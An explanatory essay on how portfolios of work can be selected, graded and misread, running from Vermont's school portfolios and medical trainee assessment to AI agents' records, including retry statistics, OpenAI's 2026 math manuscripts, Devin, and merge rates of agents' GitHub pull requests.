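The formula treats any consistent difference between students' scores as a difference between the students. In Vermont, some of these differences probably came from teachers' rules about revision. Koretz and colleagues surveyed 519 mathematics teachers in 1993 and found that 19% required at least some revision of best pieces, while 5% generally didn't allow any. In about 17% of classrooms students didn't revise at all, and in another 15% they spent more than a full class period revising a single piece.

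Rules on help varied just as much. About 70% of grade 4 teachers and 39% of grade 8 teachers forbade help from parents or other people outside school, and the rest allowed it on at least some pieces. Only about 20% of teachers required students to acknowledge the help they received, so graders usually couldn't tell how much of a piece was the student's own work.

Scores can look reliable despite such help. If a parent improves every piece, the portfolio will be consistently good and the graders may well agree on its score. The formula then counts the parent's contribution as the student's ability. Help can also hide real differences between students. Maryl Gearhart, a researcher in Los Angeles, told Viadero that the nine elementary school teachers in one study often gave the most help to the students who needed it most.

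The tasks differed too. In the first year, Koretz and colleagues looked at 100 mathematics portfolios from six classrooms and counted 154 different tasks. No classroom had a task that appeared in all of its portfolios. Some graders thought certain teachers were setting tasks too easy for the grade, apparently so that students could more readily show the qualities on the scoring sheet.

RAND checked whether the scores measured what they were supposed to. Mathematics portfolio scores should correlate more strongly with mathematics test scores than with writing test scores, but mostly they didn't. The researchers considered these results only exploratory because they had made very large corrections to the correlations to account for unreliable grading.

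A national trial in 1992 raised similar doubts about writing. Students' portfolio scores were almost unrelated to their scores on essays with a time limit of 25 to 50 minutes. Some experts thought that the two methods measured different skills, which is plausible, since planning and revising matter more in a portfolio. Koretz blamed the portfolios, telling Viadero that in a timed test "at least you know they're not getting any help". The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. If teachers had recorded who helped with each piece and how often the student revised it, researchers could have checked whether scores on the unaided pieces matched the timed essay scores better.

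### What teachers gained and what happened to the program

Teachers and principals were much more positive about the effects on lessons. In the 1993 survey, 83% of grade 4 teachers and 63% of grade 8 teachers reported spending more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios. For writing about mathematics, the figures were 89% and 77%. In the first year, more than 80% of the mathematics teachers changed their opinion of students' ability because of portfolio work, though usually only slightly. Just under half of the principals that RAND interviewed had voluntarily extended portfolios to other grades or subjects by 1992, and more than 70% had done so a year later.

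Teachers took the extra time from other work. Among grade 4 teachers, 65% spent less time on computation and 44% spent less on subjects other than mathematics and writing. Among grade 8 teachers, 54% spent less time on computation. RAND didn't measure learning directly, but about half of the teachers thought students were learning mathematics better because of the portfolios, 40% saw no difference, and 9% thought students were learning it worse.

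Vermont's officials had wanted lessons to move toward problem solving, so this shift was partly a success. But it also made the scores harder to interpret. When teachers spend more time on what the graders reward, students can score higher by learning the scoring criteria, without getting much better at mathematics generally. According to the National Academies' *Innovative Assessment*, some critics thought Vermont's teachers had begun to overemphasize the specific strategies in the scoring guide.

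Kentucky's program is stronger evidence of the problem because its scores had consequences. The program combined portfolios with several kinds of tests, and schools that made large gains received cash rewards. Scores rose, but Kentucky students' results on a national assessment and a college admissions test didn't improve comparably. Teachers also tended to score portfolios higher than independent graders did. The evidence concerns the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the inflation came from the portfolios.

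Grading was also expensive. In 1993, more than 160 Vermont teachers spent five days grading fewer than 7,000 portfolios, or fewer than nine per teacher per day. The National Academies put the cost of scoring at $13 per student. Teachers also had to find suitable tasks and help students assemble their portfolios, and most said in 1993 that this was at least as burdensome as the year before. Still, RAND found that many educators considered the program a "worthwhile burden".

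RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concluded that the program had so far been largely unsuccessful at providing high-quality data about students, but that its effects on teaching were promising. In November 1996, the state's school board voted to add mandatory standardized tests (Manzo, *Vt. To Combine Standardized Tests With Portfolios*, 1996). About 90% of Vermont's 371 schools were using the portfolios by then. Officials wanted schools to keep using them but wanted to stop comparing schools by their portfolio scores, because grading might vary.

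The National Academies' report says the program ended in the late 1990s, mainly because of the quality of the scores. But Stecher, who worked on the RAND evaluation, writes in *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform* that portfolios were still part of the state's system in 2000, with a smaller role. Stecher adds that agreement on total mathematics scores eventually became acceptable, but agreement on writing scores and scores on single criteria never did.

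Richard Mills, who had launched the program as Vermont's education commissioner, later took the same job in New York. According to Education Next's *Portfolio Assessment*, he refused when a Manhattan high school that judged its students by portfolios asked him to exempt it from the state's standardized tests.

### Observed work in medical training

Medical educators use portfolios for decisions with much higher stakes, including whether a trainee may continue and whether a doctor becomes a certified specialist. They avoid some of Vermont's problems by having someone observe much of the work. The portfolios combine several kinds of assessment:

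- In a mini clinical evaluation exercise (mini-CEX), a supervisor watches the trainee with a patient and rates what they do.
- In a direct observation of procedural skills (DOPS), the supervisor watches a practical procedure.
- In a case-based discussion, the trainee explains the decisions they made in a real case.
- In multisource feedback, several colleagues rate the trainee's work in general.

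Researchers use generalizability theory to work out how many assessments of each type a portfolio needs. For high-stakes decisions, they commonly look for a reliability of at least 0.80. *Composite reliability of a workplace-based assessment toolbox for postgraduate medical education* (2013) concludes that five mini-clinical evaluation exercises, six direct observations of procedural skills and one round of multisource feedback were enough for a reliable judgment at the end of the first year of specialist training.

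*The reliability of a portfolio* (2018) applies the same method to 67,405 assessments of 1,837 trainee anesthetists in Australia and New Zealand. It varies the number and weight of four types of assessment to find combinations that would be reliable with fewer assessments. Vermont's design left little room for this practical use of the theory, because each extra piece or grader helped so little.

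*Composite reliability of workplace-based assessment of international medical graduates* examines an Australian program for doctors who trained abroad. Over six months of employment, each doctor had at least 12 mini-CEXs and five case-based discussions, with at least six assessors. Those who passed became eligible for certification.

The requirement for six assessors makes sense in terms of the formula, because when a new person grades each new piece of work, differences in leniency average out along with differences between cases. The 1993 figures for grade 4 imply that Vermont would have needed about 23 pieces, each graded by a different person, to reach a reliability of 0.80 on one criterion, and that no number of pieces would have been enough with a single grader.

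Observation also leaves little doubt about whose work it is, because the supervisor sees the trainee do it. But the trainee knows someone is watching, so a mini-CEX may measure something closer to their best performance than their typical performance. Multisource feedback partly corrects for this, because colleagues have seen the trainee on ordinary days, but their ratings are less tied to particular pieces of work.

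A portfolio with a few very large entries can capture more of what matters than one with many short observations, but its scores can be less reliable. The National Board for Professional Teaching Standards, which certifies experienced US teachers, asks candidates for a portfolio that includes videos of their lessons. The whole assessment can take up to 400 hours. According to the National Academies, it has been praised for capturing important parts of teaching, but its reliability is relatively low because it contains so few tasks.

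### From students to agents

These calculations change when the work comes from an AI agent instead of a student or a trainee doctor. An agent can produce more work in a day than a student does in a year. A firm can run many copies of it at once, all with the same weaknesses. Its vendor can replace the model behind it overnight and keep the product's name. It can also retry a task as often as someone will pay for, so a developer who shows only its best work has far more to choose from than a fourth-grader picking seven pieces.

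## Which tasks and attempts enter the record

A vendor that publishes a portfolio must first decide what to include. Suppose the invoice agent handled 10,000 invoices between March and August. The vendor could show only the agent's best work, as Vermont's students did with theirs, or it could publish everything. It could show consecutive cases, such as the first 300 invoices starting June 1. Or it could let an outsider, such as the auditor, draw 300 at random from the full list.

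| Contents of the portfolio | Claims it can support | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best pieces | The agent once did X | Leaves out the failures |
| Everything | Existence claims, success rates, comparisons on the same kind of task, and rates of severe failure | Expensive to grade |
| Consecutive cases | Existence claims, plus success rates and comparisons for the period covered | Covers a short period, and the vendor may choose a lucky one |
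| Random draw by an outsider | Existence claims, plus success rates and comparisons for the whole period | Usually misses rare failures |

None of the four can show that the agent will behave well in conditions the record doesn't contain.

Readers can learn almost nothing about an agent's success rate from a selection of its best work. An agent that gets 98% of 10,000 invoices right could supply 300 correct entries, but so could one that gets 3% right. Publishing everything solves this, but at five minutes an invoice, the accountant would need more than 800 hours to grade it all. A full record also has to include the invoices that the agent passed to the clerk and any discarded attempts, so the vendor needs an attempt register to show that the portfolio is complete.

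Consecutive cases take less work to collect. Surgeons often report on a consecutive series of patients to show that they haven't left out the bad outcomes. But this only works if someone fixes the starting point in advance. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each invoice right, a series of 1,000 invoices will contain about a dozen runs of 20 or more successes. A vendor who picks the starting point afterwards can present any of these as 20 consecutive cases without an error. Also, at this firm's volume, 300 consecutive invoices cover less than a week, so they probably miss the end of the quarter.

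A random draw covers all six months with the same amount of grading, but it will probably miss rare failures. If the agent paid three fraudulent invoices out of the 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only about a 9% chance of including any of them. The auditor can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from risky kinds of invoice, such as first payments to new suppliers, and giving those invoices less weight when calculating the overall rate.

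### What retries do to a success rate

All of these methods select among tasks. A vendor can also select among several tries at the same task. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 60 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
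| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

An agent that fails 19 times in 20 can show a success on nearly every task if it gets 60 tries at each.

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds in 10% of its tries on half of the tasks and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is still 5% per try, but after 60 tries at each task it has succeeded on only about half of them.

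Retries are legitimate if a program can reliably recognize a correct output, because the firm can let the agent try until it produces one. An agent that succeeds on 5% of tries, with a limit of 60 tries per task, would solve 95% of the tasks and need about 19 tries per task on average. The vendor can fairly report that 95% as long as it says what the retries cost and the customer has the same checking program.

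However, retries magnify any errors in the check. Suppose the program accepts every correct output but also accepts 1 in 20 wrong ones. If 5% of the agent's tries are correct, the program accepts those plus about another 4.75% of tries that are wrong (5% of the remaining 95%), so nearly half of the accepted outputs are wrong.

Some work also allows no retries. Once the invoice agent has paid a fraudster, a correct second try doesn't bring the money back. For such tasks, the first-try success rate is the one that matters to the firm.

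### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open math problems. This is one of the largest published collections of real work by an AI system, and it included some information about failures. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

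The release therefore supports both existence claims, that the model produced particular results, and a rate claim, about how often it made progress. For example, one 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Overall, the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. By that count, it fully solved about 6% of all the problems.

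Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the manuscripts had complete Lean proofs a few days after the release. OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them.

A checked proof shows that a theorem is true no matter how the theorem was selected. If OpenAI had tried a million problems and published only one proof, that proof would be just as valid. The reader only has to confirm that the Lean code states the same theorem as the paper. This is easy for the zeta function result, because the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematics library.

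A collection of an agent's best work is useful to mathematicians because a theorem stays proved and anyone can build on it, so one success may be worth thousands of failures. But a firm that uses an agent to process invoices gains nothing from knowing that the agent once handled a difficult invoice for somebody else, because the firm needs the next one to be right.

Even in mathematics, a checked proof shows that the theorem is true, but not how many tries the model needed or how much people helped. Readers need the prompts and logs to learn that. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

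An error can undo an existence claim while hardly changing a rate. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Those papers' existence claims were lost, but even if the papers had concerned three different problems, the count would have dropped only from 372 to 369, which is still 9% of 4,000.

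The withdrawals also show that entries in a portfolio may not be independent. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, and a paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in a paper that others depend on could remove several entries at once.

### What counts as an attempt

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An agent can try and abandon many approaches in response to one prompt, so computing time is a better measure of effort than the number of prompts. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. Leech and colleagues very roughly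 convert this to between $100 and $1,000.

That figure is an average over the results, and the model also worked on more than 3,600 problems that led to no result. If it spent three hours on each of those too, it worked about 32 hours per published result, at a cost of very roughly $1,000 to $11,000. The real figure could be higher if the model kept going longer when it was stuck, or lower if it gave up early. The average is also a poor guide to the most important entry, the zeta function result, because OpenAI said it didn't come from its standard procedure.

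OpenAI had disclosed less with an earlier collection. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results and put the total cost of the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed to find the solutions at about $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the company hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on an unconfirmed rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems. If so, it solved about 2% of them, and at the same average cost per problem, the whole effort would have cost about $100,000. The number of attempts doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the model would want to know it.

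A success rate also depends on the list of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% from October with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop doesn't mean that the model got worse, because OpenAI could have raised the rate by trying easier problems or lowered it by adding 4,000 hopeless ones. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes AI's earlier mathematical results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, but notes that results differ in importance. Epoch AI therefore had mathematicians help sort its own list of open problems into tiers of significance, which allows a separate success rate for each tier.

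### How the allocation of tasks can mislead

The mix of tasks matters even more when someone compares two agents. Suppose a firm has kept complete records for Agent C and Agent D, with 1,000 tasks each and no retries:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent C | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Agent D | 190 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

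Agent D is better than agent C at both easy and hard tasks, yet its overall success rate is 26 points lower because 80% of its tasks were hard, compared with only 10% of C's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It can happen without cheating, since a sensible manager who notices that D is better will give it the harder work, which lowers its overall success rate.

To compare the agents fairly, the firm can apply each agent's success rates to the same mix of tasks. If 70% of its future tasks are easy, it should expect C to succeed on 75% of all tasks (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%) and D on 81.5% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%).

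This only works if someone labels the tasks as easy or hard before seeing the results. Otherwise a vendor can call a task hard because its agent failed. The labels may also be too coarse. If D's hard tasks were mostly handwritten invoices and C's were mostly invoices in foreign currencies, the comparison could still be unfair. The safest solution is to assign incoming tasks to the two agents at random, which balances all such differences on average, including those nobody has thought of. The drawback is that the weaker agent gets some hard tasks the firm would rather have given to the stronger one.

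Agents can also influence their own mix of tasks. Suppose an agent passes 300 of 1,000 invoices to the clerk and gets 690 of the other 700 right. It succeeded on 98.6% of the invoices it processed but only 69% of those it received. The firm can use the first rate to judge how far to trust an entry and the second to judge how much work the agent saves. If the register leaves out the invoices that went to the clerk, the firm can calculate only the first.

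Users also learn what an agent is good at. If employees stop giving it handwritten invoices after a few bad experiences, its success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't changed. The same problem affects comparisons of coding agents based on how often people accept their work. A vendor can also improve its agent's record by deliberately seeking out easy jobs.

### Devin's launch and Answer.AI's twenty tasks

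The coding agent Devin is an early example of how different selected and unselected records can look. When Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer", it published videos of the agent at work, including one in which Devin took on a job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Viewers could see that Devin had done certain things, but not how many other tasks Cognition had tried.

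In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research lab Answer.AI published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, which lists all 20 tasks they had given the AI agent Devin. It succeeded on three and failed on 14, and the other three results were inconclusive. Devin had done well at first, and one of its early successes was moving data from a Notion database into Google Sheets. If they had published at that point, they would have had a portfolio of successes. In one of the later failures, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service didn't support.

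They also couldn't find a pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would complete, and some of its failures resembled its successes. The list of failures was therefore useful beyond the 15% success rate, because it showed other users that they couldn't simply give Devin the kinds of task it was good at and do the rest themselves.

When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, it reported that Devin had solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, or 13.9%. That was far above the previous best result, and it was much closer to Answer.AI's later experience than the launch videos were. The closeness is partly luck, since the tasks were different, Answer.AI's sample of 20 was small, and Devin had changed in the ten months between the two. But anyone who read the benchmark figure at launch would have expected Devin to fail on most tasks, while the videos gave no reason to expect that.

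Answer.AI's list was not a random sample either. Its researchers chose tasks that interested them, and a firm with more routine work might have had better results. The list was still informative because they decided to include each task before they knew how it would turn out.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to have the scaffold write an entry in the attempt register whenever the agent starts a task, before anyone knows the result. If the entries are numbered consecutively, as invoices are, a deleted one leaves a gap. This takes almost no effort. But a vendor can get around it by trying tasks outside the register first and then registering only those the agent can do. An auditor can look for this by comparing the register with the vendor's bills for using the AI model. If the registered attempts account for $200 and the bills come to $4,000, most of the work was done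 outside the register. The comparison doesn't work for a company such as OpenAI, which runs its own models and so has no such bills.

Shortly before the October release, a group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton asked AI companies for something close to an attempt register. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. It asks companies that release many results at once to also report how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model tried and failed to solve. It also asks that the papers go into repositories that no AI company controls and that record later changes.

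OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of this advice. It published the number of attempted problems and the average computing time, but it released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results and put the papers in its own repository. Full disclosure would have cost OpenAI little money, but the prompts and logs might have helped competitors work out how it gets its results.

Another remedy is to have outsiders choose the tasks in advance. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems from their own research, and gave AI developers a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, OpenAI's chief scientist said the model had probably solved at least five, after first saying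 six. Readers therefore knew from the beginning that the result was about five out of ten, whereas they had only a rumor to go on for the ten August results.

But this takes a lot of expert time for a small number of tasks. Problems are no longer a fair test once they and their solutions are public, so the organizers had to write ten new ones for a second round. Nature reported in June that the organizers tested four AI systems on the new problems and had anonymous specialists grade the answers. A firm can't write its invoices in advance, but it can decide beforehand which ones the portfolio will contain, for example every invoice that arrives between June 1 and August 31.

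Success rates for long tasks are hard to measure mainly because each attempt is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues mention an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run, for about $20,000. Measuring Claude's success rate over 100 attempts would cost about $2 million. In such cases, evaluators may only be able to afford to show that the agent can do the task, and Kapoor and colleagues advise them to state how much human help they allowed and to release the logs.

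In outside sampling, the auditor rather than the vendor chooses which entries to grade. The auditor needs the complete register, access to the work behind every entry, and a qualified grader's time. Grading is manageable for 300 invoices but much more expensive for 300 legal contracts.

Access is often the hardest part, because the work usually belongs to clients. An invoice reveals what a company buys, from whom and at what price, and a law firm has a professional duty to keep its clients' documents secret. Publishing only the work of clients who agree introduces a new selection bias, since satisfied clients are more likely to agree. Suppose a vendor has 100 clients with equal amounts of work. Its agent is right 98% of the time for half of them and 90% of the time for the other half, or 94% overall. If 20 of the first group and five of the second agree to publication, the published record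 will show 96.4% accuracy, which makes the error rate appear to be 3.6% instead of 6%.

A vendor can avoid this by including auditor access in every contract from the start. The auditor then examines the sampled work on the client's own systems and publishes only totals, such as the number of tasks, attempts and errors of each kind. Outsiders can't recheck the grades, so they have to trust the auditor's judgment. The totals also can't be too detailed. For example, if only one client sends invoices in Icelandic krónur, a separate line for those invoices would reveal that client's business.

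## Acceptance by users as a grade: the record of agents' pull requests

Grading is often the most expensive part of keeping a portfolio, so it is tempting to grade work by whether its recipients accepted it, which is already known. The firm could count how many of its invoice agent's entries the clerk approved unchanged. Companies rarely publish such records, but there is a huge public one for coding agents on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code.

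Anyone who wants to change one of these projects submits the new code as a pull request. The maintainers can discuss it, ask for revisions, and then merge it into the project or close it unmerged. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Devin proposed a faster way for the scheduling app Cal.com to find free slots. A maintainer suggested a stricter test three minutes later, a second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it, all within 70 minutes. GitHub keeps the code, the dates, the discussion and the decision, so each pull request resembles a graded entry in a portfolio.

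### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 projects: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Copilot and Devin are easy to identify because they use their own accounts. The other three work through the account of the developer who launched them, so researchers rely on traces such as labels and branch names, and miss any pull requests that lack these traces.

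Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). The dataset stops at the beginning of August 2025, so its agents are now well over a year old. A later version, which Qi and colleagues used, has 2.7 million pull requests, and its subset of popular projects runs to October 24, 2025.

Agents have become far more active since then. According to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, agents opened 17 million pull requests in March 2026. Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, counts only public pull requests that carry an agent's mark, but its daily averages for May to October 2026 still add up to nearly a million a week, more than the original AIDev contained in total. Claude Code accounted for about two-thirds of the pull requests Amplifying counted, but only 459 of the 33,596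 in AIDev's popular subset, where Codex accounted for 65%.

A few projects also dominate the data. Of the 19,403 AIDev pull requests in the pool for *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), 39.3% came from one project and 57.5% from the top two combined. An average over all pull requests therefore depends heavily on how a few maintainers work.

### Merge rates by agent and task

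Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests, closed 21.6% without merging them and left 6.9% open. The merge rate was 82.6% for Codex, 53.8% for Devin and 43.0% for Copilot. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, report merge rates of 65.2% for Cursor and 59.0% for Claude Code. The overall rate mainly reflects Codex's pull requests and falls to 51% without them.

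Ehsani and colleagues also found that projects merged 84% of documentation changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Codex had a higher merge rate than Copilot in all ten main categories, so getting easier types of task doesn't fully explain its lead. Projects merged 92% of Codex's documentation changes and 61% of Copilot's, and 82% of Codex's bug fixes and 42% of Copilot's. But tasks within a category also vary in difficulty, so one agent could still have received easier tasks.

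Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared agents with people more carefully. They matched 567 Claude Code pull requests, opened in 157 projects between February and April 2025, with pull requests that the same developers had written for the same projects without the agent. Projects merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of the developers' own. Of those merged, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the developers' own needed no changes, so 46% of all Claude Code's pull requests and 53% of all the developers' own were merged exactly as first submitted.

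This design holds the developer and the project constant, but not the task. For example, 18.8% of the Claude Code changes that the researchers classified involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones.

The 83.8% is also much higher than Claude Code's 59.0% in AIDev. Watanabe and colleagues included less popular projects and left out pull requests that were still open. They also kept only developers who had submitted other work to the same project, so the maintainers probably knew them.

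### Work that users discard in private

Agents also differ in when they open a pull request. According to Logicstar's public tracker, *Agents in the Wild*, Codex opens one only after its user has approved the work, while Copilot opens a draft without prior approval.

Suppose Copilot and Codex each receive 100 tasks and do 60 of them well. Copilot opens a draft pull request for every task, and projects merge 60. Codex's users review its results in private, discard 30 bad ones and open 70 pull requests, of which projects merge 60. The agents are equally good, but Copilot's merge rate is 60% and Codex's is 86%.

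The real merge rates depend heavily on which pull requests a tracker counts. The first column of the table shows the AIDev subset. The second comes from Logicstar, which has tracked public pull requests since May 2025 and excludes those still open. The third comes from the tracker PRarena, as reproduced in SourcePulse's *PRarena by aavetis*, and excludes drafts.

| Agent | Merged, out of all opened (AIDev) | Merged, out of all closed (Logicstar) | Merged, out of those ready for review (PRarena) |
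| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 82.6% | 93.4% | 87.9% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 87.3% | – |
| Devin | 53.8% | 74.1% | – |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 77.4% | 92.7% |

Codex leads Copilot by 40 points in the first column and by 16 in the second, but trails by 5 in the third. Some of this variation comes from differences in the projects and periods covered, but the choice of denominator matters even within one dataset. If Logicstar counted open pull requests as failures, Codex's lead would grow from 16 points to 24. Logicstar's rate for human developers, 80.3%, falls between the two agents' rates, but concluding from this that Codex is better than people would be as rash as ranking the agents by a single column.

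The third column isn't a fair comparison either. A user who marks a Copilot draft as ready has already judged it worth reviewing, so this figure leaves out failed drafts, just as Codex's leaves out discarded attempts. A fair comparison would need the number of tasks each agent received. If Codex's users had discarded 48% of its attempts, its success rate per task in AIDev would have equaled Copilot's (0.52 × 82.6% ≈ 43%). GitHub has no record of discarded attempts, so private screening might explain the whole gap or only part of it.

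### Merges without a recorded review

A merge is better evidence if somebody checked the code first. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular subset. AI tools were the only reviewers of another 23%, so about 84% had no recorded human review. Later papers sometimes misquote the 61.4% figure. For example, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, give it as the share without human review.

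Projects may review little of anyone's work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that humans reviewed 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on people's work.

A maintainer can also read the code and merge it without writing anything. Russo (2026) found in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's popular subset were merged within six minutes of opening. That is too short for a careful review of a large change, but the user may have read the code before opening the pull request. Qi and colleagues point out that with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person who launched the agent usually also merges its work. That person may have checked it thoroughly, but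 the merge isn't an independent grade.

More recently, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026. The share ranged from 12.5% for Cursor to 66.7% for Claude Code. The overall figure can't be compared directly with the 84% from AIDev, which includes unmerged pull requests and covers different projects. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which tracked projects over time, did find that review of agents' work was becoming more common, though still less common than review of human work.

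### What a rejection means

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests to find out why projects had turned them down. They took them from AIDev projects with at least 500 stars and left out pull requests that only bots had reviewed. The reasons fell into three groups:

- 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, such as code that failed its tests.
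- 31.2% had reasons unrelated to the quality of the code. For example, someone else had already made the change, or the pull request was only a test.
- 33.1% had no visible reason.

The 35.7% is therefore a minimum. If every unexplained rejection was also the agent's fault, the share would be 69%.

These reasons greatly affect how Devin compares with Codex. In the data that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, projects had rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's. But clear failures made up 24% of Devin's sampled rejections and 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these figures gives a clear-failure rate of about 11% for Devin and 14% for Codex. Counting all the unexplained rejections as failures too raises the rates to about 25% and 24%. The samples (153 rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex) are too small to show that either agent was better, even though their merge rates were 17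 points apart.

Ehsani and colleagues similarly analyzed 600 rejected pull requests. In 38% of cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed, and another 23% duplicated other work. Failed tests and builds accounted for 17%.

Some rejections are failures of the agent even though the code isn't at fault. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) describes cases in which Devin became unreachable or Copilot hit a usage limit. A customer who needed the work would reasonably count these cases as failures.

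Counting merges can also give an agent too much credit. In 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, a reviewer had given feedback that the agent then acted on or had changed the code themselves. The merged code doesn't show how much of the work was the agent's own, just as a student's portfolio in Vermont didn't show how much a parent had helped.

### The author's standing and the project's habits

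Maintainers also consider who sent a pull request. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Tsay and colleagues examined 659,501 pull requests. The submitter's earlier dealings with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern for agents. They studied 1,262 pull requests in which six agents tried to make software run faster. Projects accepted 31% to 37% of the pull requests from agents with the shortest records of merged work in the project, and 70% from agents with the longest. Pull requests with tests fared no better than those without.

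Maintainers may have learned to trust certain agents, or an agent may simply suit one project's code better than another's. A project may also merge almost everything, so any agent that works there soon has a long record. Acceptance was also higher in projects that had merged most earlier agent pull requests (84%) than in those that had merged few of them (33%). If maintainers do trust agents with long records, people have a reason to build such records on purpose, as with the agent-run account Kai Gritun.

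Russo measured the project's influence with the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that lies between projects. It was 0.39 for the time agents' pull requests waited for a decision, even after adjusting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and various features of the project. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the variance between projects was 1.76 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. Projects also differed more in how often they rejected agents' work than in how often they rejected people's. An agent's merge rate in one project is therefore a poor guide to how it will fare in another.

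### Defects that appear after the merge

Reviewers can only judge what they can see at the time. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged pull requests for 30 days to see which ones needed repairs. They looked for later bug fixes that touched the same files, then used an AI model, which they had checked against human judgments, to classify whether each fix repaired the earlier change.

Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix in the same files, but 4.5% had a confirmed repair. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that wrote the original code opened about 70% of the repairs.

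The true share of defective changes is probably higher than 4.5%, because the method misses unnoticed defects and repairs made after 30 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research on problems that agents introduced and automated code checkers flagged, 22.7% of which remained in the projects' latest versions. The number of repairs also depends on how hard people look for defects, so a careless project may appear to have better code.

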